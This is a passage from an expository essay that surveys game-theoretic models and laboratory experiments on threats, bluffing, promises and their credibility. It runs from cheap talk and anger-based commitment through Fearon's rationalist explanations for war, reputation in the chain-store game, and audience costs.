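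Schultz's game also avoids the objection that nobody makes such decisions by tossing a coin. Each state knows how well it would do in a war but not how well the other would. Targets that expect to lose less resist and the rest concede, so only the threatener is uncertain about the target's response. A population of Bobs who differed slightly in what they stood to lose would behave the same way.

Alice and Bob's game shares several assumptions with these models. Each side knows how common each type of opponent is, revises its beliefs correctly and works out the other's best reply. The threatener makes one demand and gets one answer. Other models change some of the details. In *A theory of pre litigation settlement* (He, 2018), plaintiffs with the most valuable cases sue straight away, while the rest send identical demands, so the most resolute parties make no threats. Bluffing may not even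 require uncertainty about the threatener. In *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985), a plaintiff can win a settlement from a defendant who knows that the plaintiff is unlikely to go to trial.

### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, although the listener's response may. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, who knows her own ability and wants a job at a company that does not. Suppose a demanding job would suit her only if her ability is high. She then has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. But if she wants that job whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim that it is high. Alice is in the second situation, because she wants Bob to think she is resolute whether or not she is.

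If Alice loses nothing when a bluff fails, an Alice who would lose $100 by pressing the button will also back down, so nobody is resolute any more. In the corresponding case of Schultz's game, the target would resist any threat, so nobody makes one. If Alice instead gained from pressing, she would still do it, but Bob would have to consider whether she would press even after he paid. Shavell and Spier find that the victim of such a threatener pays nothing if the game has a fixed number of periods. If the game can continue without end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds off in order to receive the next one.

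Suppose instead that 5% of Alices would enjoy punishing a refusal but would leave Bob alone if he paid. Merely threatening him would not help them either. If Bob paid even occasionally, every Alice who was unwilling to punish him would make the threat too, since she would have nothing to lose. Only 5% of threats would then be genuine, and Bob would do better to refuse. If 10% of Alices were willing to punish him, he could pay everyone who threatened him, but he still could not tell from a threat whether that Alice would carry it out.

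Farrell and Rabin also point out that it can always be rational to ignore cheap talk. If Bob pays no attention to what Alice says, she may as well talk at random, and he is then right to ignore her. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the parties share a language and have no reason to lie, but a threatener usually has a reason to lie.

Free talk can still be informative if different types of speaker want different things or face different costs. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that free messages carry no information when every type of sender wants the same response, but that even a very small difference in what a message costs each type can make them somewhat informative. The original illustration has such a difference, because a refusal costs a resolute Alice $100 and a reluctant one $250. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*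 shows that states bargaining over two issues at once can also change each other's beliefs with costless threats, presumably because pressing one issue reveals something about how much a state cares about the other.

### How real targets may differ from Bob

Bob may refuse on principle. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that paying can encourage others to threaten him, so giving in may cost him more than the $1,000. If paying Alice would also lead to $2,000 of further losses, he should refuse unless at least 30% of threats are genuine. If Bob were known never to pay, Alice would have no reason to threaten him, at least if she cared only about the money.

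The principle protects Bob less if Alice cannot tell that he holds it. Suppose half of all Bobs never pay and look just like the others. The rest will then pay 40% of the time, so threateners still get paid 20% of the time and bluff just as often as before. Bluffing becomes unprofitable only when more than 80% of Bobs refuse on principle. Above about 91%, resolute Alices would also lose by making threats. A target can also pretend to be obstinate, but Schelling thought real obstinacy worked better because it is more convincing.

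Bob may also misjudge how many threateners are resolute, and overestimates last longer than underestimates. If he thinks 12% are resolute when only 5% are, he pays everyone, every reluctant Alice bluffs, and he never sees what would have happened if he had refused. If he underestimates the share, he refuses, and sometimes Alice presses the button, which gives him evidence of his mistake. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

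Finally, Bob could test Alice by defying her a little. Suppose she wants the $1,000 in ten instalments and he withholds the first. If a resolute Alice would respond by destroying a tenth of his money and a reluctant one would do nothing, then at a 10% chance of resoluteness he saves $100 and loses $100 on average. The test therefore costs him nothing on average, and he learns which kind of Alice he faces before the other nine instalments fall due. But a reluctant Alice might punish him too, in order to seem resolute. If destroying a tenth of his money costs her $50, she should do it whenever it raises her chance of collecting the remaining $900 by more than about six percentage points. Her punishment would then no longer prove that she was resolute. The test is also far more dangerous if a resolute Alice would answer any shortfall by destroying all his money, since Bob would then risk an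 average loss of $1,000 to save $100.

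## What people do with threats and promises in experiments

Alice cares only about money, so she doesn't carry out threats or promises unless she can bind herself. But in laboratory experiments, some subjects give up money to punish someone who ignored their threat, and many keep promises that nobody could enforce. Experimenters can record every defied threat and compare people who could send messages with people who could not.

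### Nine threats and ten promises

Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, paired students at the Stockholm School of Economics who stayed anonymous and played only once. One student, the investor, could spend 60 kronor (about $8 at the time) to create 100 kronor. The partner then proposed how to divide the 100 kronor. If the investor refused, neither got any of it, and the investor had lost the 60.

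A selfish investor would accept any positive offer, so a selfish partner would offer almost nothing. An investor who foresaw this would not invest. Investors would therefore like to threaten to refuse low offers, and partners would like to promise high ones, but neither the threat nor the promise is binding. The experimenters ran the game without messages, with a written message from the investor, and with a written message from the partner before the investor decided. They did not suggest what anyone should write.

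| | No messages | Investor writes | Partner writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Investors who invested | 14 (35%) | 21 (64%) | 16 (53%) |
| Average offer to the investor (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Average profit from investing (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | +8.8 |

Nine of the 21 investors who wrote a message threatened to refuse anything below a stated share. Four partners met the demand. Four of the five investors who were offered less accepted anyway, including one who had threatened to refuse less than 80 kronor and took 30. The fifth refused an even split. So eight of the nine threats went unfulfilled, four because the partner met the demand and four because the investor backed down.

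Ten of the 16 investments in the last column followed an explicit promise. Seven partners had promised 80 kronor and three had promised 70, and all ten kept their word. Investors trusted their own threats about as much as their partners' promises, but investing was profitable on average only when the partner could make a promise.

These numbers are very small. If one of five defied threats was carried out, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to about 70%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between threats and promises. If people were equally likely to follow through on both, a gap this large would appear about four times in a thousand. A referee suggested another explanation, that investors had spotted the insincere promises and declined to invest. Partners made 17 promises of 70 or 80 kronor, and only ten were followed by an investment. Ellingsen and Johannesson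 doubted that anyone could detect insincerity in a short note from a stranger, but they accepted that only a different experiment could settle the question.

### Fairness and the cost of breaking one's word

To explain these results, Ellingsen and Johannesson combined two motives. They took the first from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. Each krona by which a person is behind the other costs that person α, and each krona by which they are ahead costs β. The second motive is a cost l for breaking one's word. An investor who has threatened to refuse low offers will then really refuse any offer below

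(100α + l)/(1 + 2α).

Without a threat, l drops out of the formula. The estimate of l is about 24 kronor, with a wide margin of error (4 to 44).

| Dislike of being behind (α) | Refuses offers below, without a threat | Refuses offers below, after a threat | Added by the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 33 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | 44 | 47 | 3 |

The threat adds less when α is high because each extra krona both gives the investor money and narrows the gap with the partner. Turning it down hurts more, so a given cost of breaking one's word supports a smaller threat. For a partner who dislikes being ahead, an extra krona is worth less than its face value. At β = 0.25 it is worth half a krona, so a cost of 24 kronor for breaking one's word can sustain a promise 48 kronor above what the partner would otherwise have offered, up to the fair offer of 80.

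The study's conclusion is that fair-mindedness makes promises more credible and threats less credible. The part about threats holds for the ones investors most wanted to make, although the fair-minded investors in the table still refuse more than the selfish one does. Sixteen of the 21 messages asked for 80 kronor, which splits the net gain of 40 equally. To refuse every offer below 80, a selfish investor would need l to be 80 kronor, and one with α = 1 would need it to be 140. Refusing leaves the investor 60 kronor behind the partner. Accepting an even split of 50 each also leaves a gap of 60, because the investor is down 10 and the partner up 50, and any better offer leaves a smaller gap. An investor who hates inequality therefore has no fairness reason to refuse more than 50.

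The model cannot explain why one investor refused 60 kronor and another refused 75, although the authors wondered whether the second had understood the offer. It also uses the same parameter, l, for threats and promises, while the authors ask whether people feel a stronger urge to keep promises than to carry out threats.

They also point out that their result depends on who makes the threats. The threats came from the investor, who had already spent 60 kronor and was the weaker side, for whom extra money mattered more, while the promises came from the stronger side. They suggest studying the opposite case, in which the stronger side threatens and the weaker side promises, as with a kidnapper and a hostage.

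### Four hundred threats

A much larger experiment gave the threatener a better position. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, draft of February 2025) describes sessions at Virginia Tech in which 294 participants each played 20 rounds with changing partners. The proposer could share $20, keeping $7 and leaving the responder $13, or grab, which would give the proposer $17 and the responder $3. After a grab, the responder could accept or punish, which left both with nothing. The experimenters varied the payoffs so that punishing cost the responder between $1 and $5. In half of the sessions, the responder could first send the proposer any message of up to 140 characters that did not identify the sender.

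If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept every grab, so the proposer would always grab, whatever the message. The table shows the actual outcomes, with the last row calculated from the draft's percentages.

| Message | Games | Proposer shares | Proposer grabs, responder accepts | Proposer grabs, responder punishes | Grabs punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to punish | 401 | 264 | 78 | 59 | 43% |
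| Any other message | 349 | 162 | 154 | 33 | 18% |
| No messages possible | 720 | 275 | 316 | 129 | 29% |

Of the 401 threats, 342 (85%) went unfulfilled. In about three quarters of these, the target complied, and in the rest the responder did not punish the grab. Targets complied 66% of the time and responders punished 43% of defiance, so by the earlier formula they carried out 15% of all threats.

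The participants also played a longer version in which the proposer had to grab twice and the responder could write only after the first grab. The experimenters thought people might be readier to threaten somebody who had provoked them. Of the 308 threats, 169 worked. The responder backed down after 79 and punished the proposer after 60. Responders again carried out 43% of the threats that proposers defied.

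Threateners followed through more often in the American game than in Stockholm, and the payoffs may be one reason. Refusing an even split cost a Swedish investor and the partner 50 kronor each. In the $7 version of the American game, punishing costs the responder $3 and the proposer $17, which also removes the inequality by leaving both with nothing. On Fehr and Schmidt's model, any responder with α above about 0.21 would punish, which would be 70% of people according to the distribution of tastes that Ellingsen and Johannesson borrowed from earlier experiments. Without messages, 38% of responders punished at that price, so fairness seems to push behavior in the right direction, but the model predicts too much punishment. Responders punished far less when it cost them more. Without messages, they punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 and 8% when it cost them $5.

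Proposers overestimated the risk of punishment. In the sessions with messages, they put its chance at 60% on average after reading the message, while responders put their own chance of punishing at 45%. Without messages the figures were 41% and 38%, so the opportunity to send messages raised proposers' estimates by 19 percentage points and responders' by 7. In the $7 version, a proposer who cared only about expected earnings should share when the chance of punishment exceeds 10/17, or 59%. Some of the proposers who shared were probably giving in to bluffs.

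Messages increased responders' earnings and reduced proposers', raising the pair's combined earnings by $1.05 per game. Every outcome except punishment gives the pair $20, so the gain came entirely from less frequent punishment, which fell from about 18% of games to 13%.

### How anger can make a threat credible

A dislike of inequality may explain why people punish, but it cannot explain why a message changes what people do, because the sums of money stay the same. Dufwenberg and colleagues propose that anger explains the effect. They build on a model from *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith, 2019), in which people's feelings depend on what they expected.

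In the model, people are frustrated when they can no longer get what they expected. Frustration equals the expected payoff minus the best payoff still available, or zero if there is no shortfall. It makes them want to hurt the other player, so that they act as if their payoff were

own money − θ × frustration × the other's money,

where θ measures how prone they are to anger.

A responder in the $7 version who is certain that the proposer will share expects $13. After a grab the most she can get is $3, so her frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ, and punishing is worth zero. She punishes if θ is above 3/170, about 0.018. If she had expected a grab and planned to accept it, she would have expected only $3, so the grab would not have frustrated her and she would have accepted it however prone to anger she was.

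For a responder with a high enough θ, the game therefore has two equilibria. In one, she expects sharing and would punish a grab, so the proposer shares. In the other, both expect a grab, which she accepts. A threat can move the players from the second equilibrium to the first. If she threatens to punish a grab and thinks the proposer believes her, she comes to expect $13. A grab would then make her angry enough to carry out the threat, which makes the threat credible.

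However, Battigalli (2025) notes in the lecture slides *Threats and Anger* that a responder who plans to reject a greedy offer is less frustrated when it comes, because she already expected to earn nothing in that case. He adds that guilt helps people keep promises, which they have to do when play goes as expected, and anger helps them carry out threats, which they have to do only when it doesn't.

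The experiment offers some support for the model. Responders who expected the proposer to share were more likely to punish a grab. Those who rated their anger at a grab above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 also punished more often, and those who had mostly sent threats reported slightly more anger than the others. But responders rated their anger after the last round, so they may have been rationalising what they had already done.

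Other tests of the model have had mixed results. Battigalli cites an experiment by Persson in which the simplest version, where frustration makes people aggressive towards anyone, did not explain the behaviour of unlucky losers well. Versions in which people are angry only with those they blame may do better. An ultimatum experiment by Aina, Battigalli and Gamba found differences between men and women, but accounts differ on which group the model fits better. Battigalli's slides report that it fits men better, while Dufwenberg, Li and Smith's *Threats* (2019), an earlier version of the American paper, reports that it fits women better. The slides also cite evidence that people retaliate less if they have to wait before acting on their frustration. Threats that rest on anger may therefore be less credible if they would have to be carried out much later.

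A broken promise can provoke the same anger. In a companion experiment, *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) let people punish a partner who had exploited their investment. They report that broken promises led to costly punishment. A promise thus gives the investor a reason to retaliate if the partner breaks it, which may be partly why the promise is believable.

Anger may help a threatener most if the target can see it. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* reports on an online negotiation study with 870 participants by Reed, DeScioli and Pinker. They reasoned that an angry face should make a threat to walk away more credible, because people find facial expressions harder to control than words. It should add nothing to a demand for an even split, which is already believable. Participants at Virginia Tech had only text, so their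 threats may have been less convincing than the same words spoken in person.

### Do threats commit people or reveal them?

Responders who sent threats punished 43% of grabs, while those who sent other messages punished 18%. Making a threat may have made people more likely to punish, either because it angered them or because they wanted to keep their word. But the people who made threats may also have been those who would have punished anyway. In the survey at the end, responders who had sent more threats said they were more willing to punish unfair treatment and less inclined to think well of others.

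The sessions without messages help to separate these explanations. If threats made people punish when they otherwise would not have, punishment should have been more common in the sessions with messages. But in the shorter game, responders punished 28% of grabs with messages and 29% without. Across both games, the rate was 30.3% with or without messages. This is consistent with messages only sorting responders into those who would punish and those who would not.

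Dufwenberg and colleagues answer that deterrence hides the effect. A responder can punish only if the proposer grabs. If threats deter grabs against the responders who would have punished them, the remaining grabs fall mostly on milder people. Responders' willingness to punish could then have risen without changing the observed rate of punishment. They therefore use the plans that responders stated in every game, including games where the proposer shared. In the 2019 version's regressions, messages raised the stated probability of punishing by 5.6 percentage points. Actual punishment changed by −1.6 points, with a standard error of 3.5, so the data are still compatible with an increase of about five points.

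Stated plans predicted choices well, with a correlation of 0.73, but they are weaker evidence than choices. Responders received a flat $5 for answering such questions, regardless of their answers, and a responder who had just written "grab and I will punish you" may have wanted to give a matching answer. One form of selection is that grabs in the sessions with messages came somewhat more often from the versions where punishing was expensive than grabs in the other sessions did. Reweighting them to match the other sessions raises the rate of punishment only from 30.3% to about 31.7%, so most of the hidden effect would have to come from proposers sensing which responders were serious.

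The draft also reports regressions with controls for individual subjects, in which the odds of punishing were about 3.4 times higher after a threat. This suggests that stable differences between people don't fully explain the link between threats and punishment. But the same person may threaten in the rounds when they already mean to punish. In the survey, responders in the sessions with messages described themselves as more vengeful than those in the other sessions did, but this doesn't show whether the two groups differed from the start or sending threats changed how people saw themselves. The experiment gives good evidence that people who threaten are more likely to punish, and weaker evidence that threatening makes them do so.

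In ultimatum games, one person proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Dufwenberg and colleagues cite two studies of these games. In Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), responders who threatened to reject low offers received higher offers and were also more likely to reject low ones. Those responders chose to threaten, so this result too may reflect who they were rather than an effect of threatening. In Rankin (2003), responders could request an amount. Proposers offered more when the request was larger, and responders rejected offers more often when they could make requests. The second result is better evidence that making a request changes how people respond to offers, because it compares games with and without requests, but the requests also changed the offers that responders had to judge.

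### Threats within a group

Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013), in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*, made everyone announce a threat, so that nobody could reveal their character by choosing to make one. Their 200 participants, at the University of Rennes, played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common account. Every member then received 0.4 units for each unit in the account, so contributing a unit left its owner 0.6 units worse off but brought the group 1.6. If all four gave everything, each would end up with 32 units instead of 20.

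After seeing what the others had given, members could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. In the main condition, each point cost the punisher one unit and the punished member two. A member who contributed nothing instead of 20 gained 12 units, so a total of six points from the rest of the group cancelled the gain. In the treatment with threats, everyone first announced how many points they would assign for each possible contribution. These announcements were not binding, and each member saw only the total that the other three had announced.

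Threats raised contributions significantly, even though members typically threatened far more punishment than they later imposed. They also punished a given contribution more heavily than members of groups that could not make threats. Since everyone had to announce a threat, this is some evidence that announcing one makes people more willing to carry it out. It is not conclusive, because a low contribution may have looked worse in a group whose other members were giving more. At first, the cost of the extra punishment offset the gain from higher contributions, and groups became modestly better off only after many rounds.

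In a further treatment, members could compare the punishment others had threatened with the punishment they had imposed, and could then punish again. Members did punish those who had failed to carry out their threats. As a result, people made milder threats, and contributions and earnings fell back to roughly the level of groups without threats. Part of the benefit of threats had apparently come from people exaggerating them.

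Whether punishment leaves a group better off also depends on the details of the game. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a large study of many versions of this game, found that punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. The effect depended on the number of rounds and whether the group could communicate, among other features, and how much a longer game helped depended on whether the group could talk. The modest gain in Rennes may therefore not carry over to other groups.

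### Whether people feel bound by a threat

People seem to think that a speaker must keep a promise but may drop a threat. *Compelling Promises and Hollow Threats* (Verbrugge, Dieussaert and colleagues, 2005) cites a study by Ohm and Thompson that asked whether a speaker was obliged to do what they had said once the condition was met. The answer was yes in 90% of responses about promises and 37% of responses about threats. In earlier work on reasoning by Verbrugge's team, some participants explained that promises should be kept, while others dismissed a statement because it was only a threat.

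In the new experiment, 39 secondary-school students read short scenes, such as two girls quarrelling at a party, each with a list of things that one character might threaten or promise. The students rated from 1 to 7 how likely the character was to say each thing and how likely she was to do it. The average gap between saying and doing was 0.84 points for threats and 0.34 for promises. Nearly all of the difference came from statements that were hard to believe, such as one girl's threat to kill the other over an insult. For these, the gap was 1.40 for threats and 0.52 for promises. For believable statements, it was 0.28 and 0.15, which is not a significant difference. Because the researchers had chosen threats and promises that the students thought equally likely to be carried out, the larger gap for threats means that the students expected people to make wild threats more readily than wild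 promises.

These were judgements about other people, made with nothing at stake, but they fit the behaviour in Stockholm, where people kept all ten promises and carried out only one of the five threats that were defied. They also suggest that the assumption in the Stockholm model of an equal penalty for breaking a promise and abandoning a threat was wrong. One likely reason for the difference is that someone who was promised money has a claim to it and can complain if it does not come, whereas the target of an abandoned threat is glad to be let off.

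The psychologist Beller, whose work Verbrugge and colleagues discuss, finds that threats also create an obligation, which is to spare a target who complies. On this view, a threatener who backs down after the target refuses has broken no duty, and people would feel most bound by the assurance that a target who complies won't be punished.

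## Why some threats are carried out, and how often states do so

Anger and a wish to keep one's word may explain why people in experiments carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. A threatener that cares only about the outcome can also have reasons to carry out a threat. The target may have refused because it could not tell that the threatener was serious, or the threatener may want its next target to take it seriously. Both sides may also have bound themselves to incompatible demands, or one of them may not have seen clearly what the other was claiming.

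### When the target cannot tell who is serious

Fighting is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with a dispute over $100. Each state can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if the first state would win with probability p, and war would cost the two states c₁ and c₂ as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

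This result assumes that the states do not like gambling and can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can pay each other, link issues or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

His own explanation is that states have private information about how willing and able they are to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. In his model, a challenger takes part of the prize, and a defender who has threatened to fight then either accepts the loss or goes to war. Suppose war would cost the challenger $20 and the defender either $20, if it is reluctant, or $5, if it is resolute. A reluctant defender expects $30 from war and a resolute one expects $45, so each will accept a loss that leaves it at least that much. If the challenger knew which defender it faced, it would take $70 from a reluctant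 one or $55 from a resolute one, and neither would fight.

If it doesn't know, it has to choose between a safe $55 and a risky $70. When a quarter of defenders are resolute, the larger claim earns it

0.75 × $70 + 0.25 × $30 = $60

on average, so it takes $70, and war follows a quarter of the time. It would settle for $55 only if more than 37.5% of defenders were resolute. The defenders who fight are exactly the ones whose threats were sincere.

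Announcements would not help if the defender lost nothing by making them, because a reluctant defender would make them too, as with Alice's cheap talk. Fearon proves that the challenger makes the same claim whatever it hears (leaving aside cases in which it chooses at random), and the risk of war does not change.

Fearon finds this problem in the weeks before the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the Germans knew he would have had reason to say it even if he didn't. The German chancellor hid how firmly he supported Austria, and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, so that Germany would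 not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back off.

A state can make its threat more informative by doing something a less resolute state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops. But such a step often works as a signal only because it creates a real risk of war. A resolute state may therefore run that risk to be believed, and Fearon points out that these signals can make war more likely.

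States can also disagree about who would win. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not change the Russians' minds simply by announcing this, because they would have had no reason to believe it.

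Fearon's other main explanation is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain that both prefer to war. A target in this position may defy a threat it believes, because it does not believe the assurance that it will be spared if it complies.

### Executing one threat so that the next one works

If Alice has only one Bob to threaten, pressing the button after he refuses to pay just loses her $500. But if she has ten and the first refuses, pressing it may persuade some of the other nine to pay, just as punishing one missed instalment could make Bob more likely to pay the remaining ones.

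The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this reasoning is weaker than it looks. In his game, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and one rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. The store earns 5 in a town if the rival stays out, 2 if the rival enters and the store tolerates it, and 0 if the store starts a price war. The rival gets 1, 2 and 0 respectively. In the last town, the store has no future rivals to frighten, so it tolerates the newcomer. A price war in the nineteenth town would not change that, so the store has no reason to fight there either, and the rival, knowing this, enters. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. The store should therefore never fight, and should earn 40 in total rather than something closer to 100. Selten accepted the logic but did not expect a sensible store to behave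 this way, so he called the result a paradox.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) proposed the same solution. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the store likes fighting, a store that dislikes it has a reason to fight early on, because tolerating one rival would show all the others that it dislikes fighting.

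Suppose Alice meets three Bobs in turn, each of whom knows how she treated the earlier ones. One Alice in twenty is resolute and presses after any refusal. The rest are reluctant and lose $500 by pressing. If they back down, their only loss comes from what later Bobs learn from it. As before, a Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that Alice will press is at least 10%.

- The third Bob knows that a reluctant Alice would have no further targets and would back down. If he has learned nothing new about her, he puts the chance that she is resolute at 5%, so he refuses.
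- If the second Bob refuses and Alice backs down, the third knows that she is reluctant and refuses too. If she presses, he becomes less sure. In equilibrium, reluctant Alices press with probability 0.47, which raises the third Bob's estimate to exactly 10%. He then pays half the time, which just covers the $500. Counting the resolute ones, half of all Alices would press against the second Bob. He would lose $5,000 on average by refusing, so he pays.
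- If the first Bob refuses, every Alice presses. A reluctant one loses $500 and then collects $1,000 from the second Bob. If she backed down, she would collect nothing from either of the others.

Carrying out the threat therefore leaves her $500 better off than backing down. With ten Bobs, pressing the button once against the first would secure payments from the next eight, so she would spend $500 to collect $8,000. Pressing it keeps the later Bobs from finding out that she is reluctant, but it doesn't convince them that she is resolute, since a reluctant Alice would have pressed it too. Even if only one Alice in 500 were resolute, the first eight of ten Bobs would still pay.

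The first Bob would pay if he followed this reasoning, so reputation explains why a threatener would punish an early refusal but not why Bob refused. He may have misjudged the threatener, been unable to pay, or had his own reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a long contest between two parties who are each unsure about the other. It resembles a war of attrition, in which both keep accepting losses until one gives in.

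There is some evidence that targets consider a threatener's past behavior. Peterson's *Sending a message* examined American threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000. According to a summary by PoliSciData, targets were significantly less likely to comply when the United States had recently backed down from a threat against someone else. The theory predicts this, but the same pattern could arise if a government reluctant to impose sanctions both dropped its earlier threats and made unconvincing new ones.

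### Commitments that collide

Reputation can give even a single threatener a reason to follow through. When both parties can commit themselves, they may carry out their threats even if each knows exactly what the other wants. Schelling saw bargaining as a contest in which each side tries to convince the other that it is committed, and Crawford modeled this idea formally in 1982. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives the example of a union leader who has repeatedly announced that they will step down unless wages rise by 50%. If the employer has vowed just as publicly to refuse, neither can easily back down.

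In the one-shot version of Pei's game, two players divide a sum. Each either stays flexible or pays to commit to a demand. If only one commits, that player gets what they demanded. If both stay flexible, they keep the status quo division, and if they commit to incompatible demands, both get nothing. A player has no reason to pay to commit to a demand no larger than their status quo share. Once each player knows that the other won't make such a commitment, committing to anything less than the whole sum is also a mistake, so each player either demands the whole sum or stays flexible.

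Suppose the sum is $100, the status quo is an even split, committing costs $10 and both players care only about money. In one kind of equilibrium, only one of them commits and the other gives way. In another, they are in symmetrical positions and each commits with probability m. Committing must then be worth as much as staying flexible:

(1 − m) × $100 − $10 = (1 − m) × $50,

so m is 0.8. Both commit 64% of the time and destroy the $100. If committing cost only $1, m would be 0.98 and they would destroy the money about 96% of the time. Cheaper commitments make the collision more likely because each player is more willing to gamble that the other has stayed flexible.

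Pei shows that a lasting relationship can reduce this danger if each division becomes the status quo for the next round. A player who stays flexible then risks letting the other take everything and set a precedent. Both players therefore have a reason to commit to half, and in some equilibria, patient players with low commitment costs do so almost every time. The proof does not guarantee that real parties would find these equilibria.

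### Claims that the other side cannot see clearly

Schelling warned about messages that arrive too late, and a similar problem arises in disputes where one side acts first. A government may threaten to fight if a neighbour takes too much, but then be unable to tell how much the neighbour has taken. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the example of installations on contested islands, which may be for civilian or military use.

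In his model, a claimant takes a share x of something worth 1. The responder sees only an imprecise signal of x and either accepts the claim or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The share x can exceed 1, for instance if the claimant does damage that is worse for the responder than fighting would be. Each side knows the other's preferences, so Fearon's explanation, that states have private information about their resolve, does not apply.

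Wolitzky finds that, whenever the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes exactly 1, which leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. The claimant would take more than 1 if the responder accepted whatever it saw, which would make accepting a mistake, and would gain nothing by being moderate if the responder always fought. In the most peaceful equilibrium, the responder fights only if the signal is above a cutoff. The cutoff has to be low enough that the claimant would lose more from the added risk of conflict than it would gain by taking slightly more.

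The frequency of conflict depends on how clear the signal is. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, Wolitzky's condition puts the cutoff at about 1.17, and conflict breaks out 4.5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it breaks out about 17% of the time. In these conflicts, the responder punishes a claimant who did exactly what the responder expected. It has to do so occasionally, since otherwise the claimant would take more. The claimant can't prevent conflict by announcing that its claim is modest, because it would say the same if the claim were large.

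When the same parties meet repeatedly, deterrence depends on who sees the signal. If both see it, the responder can set a public threshold and fight whenever the signal crosses it, which can persuade the claimant to take less. If the responder let one crossing pass, both would know that deterrence had broken down. If only the responder sees the signal, Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies cannot deter the claimant in this way. He also considers conflicts that can never be reversed once they start. The probability that such a conflict has started approaches certainty over time, even if the risk in any single round is small.

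### What leaders lose by backing down

In the bluffing example, Alice lost $250 in standing if she made a threat and then backed down. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) assumes that national leaders face a similar penalty, called an audience cost, which grows as a public confrontation continues. At each moment, a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Suppose Alice's penalty starts at zero and rises by $100 a day. After five days it equals the $500 cost of pressing the button, and from then on she would rather press than back down. If Bob also has supporters who would punish him for giving in, he may become unwilling to give in before he learns that she is no longer willing to back down. She will then carry out a threat that she might have dropped on the first day.

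Audience costs could affect a crisis in two ways. A leader who risks a penalty for backing down shows that they probably mean what they say, and a large enough penalty gives them a new reason to fight. Fearon inferred that democracies should do better in crises, since their leaders have to answer to the public.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to look for these costs. Respondents judged hypothetical leaders, some of whom had made a threat and backed down. They disapproved of such leaders across a wide range of conditions, and more strongly the further the leader had escalated. They complained about inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts.

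Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* objects that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the political cost of going to war. The comparison matters because a penalty smaller than the execution cost, like Alice's $400 deposit, does not make a threatener follow through. Trager's two survey experiments therefore measure approval of the president after each possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

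Leaders may also be able to avoid much of the penalty. In another survey experiment, Levendusky and Horowitz found that audience costs fell sharply when the president could justify backing down with new information. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) reports this result and adds that a survey makes a broken threat more noticeable than ordinary news coverage would.

They searched the history of crises since 1945 for leaders who had actually suffered such a penalty. They picked cases that should have favoured the theory, such as clear ultimatums backed by a show of force, and still found hardly any evidence for it. The most telling case would be one in which a public that had opposed military action punished its leader for not carrying out a threat. They did not find a clear example. They give several reasons:

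- Leaders prefer vague threats. "Grave consequences" commits a government to very little, and it can later say that the opponent's act was not the kind it had meant.
- The public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier statement.
- People who think that their country's honour is at stake will resent a retreat whether or not the leader made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not seem to reason about a democratic leader's audience as the theory requires.

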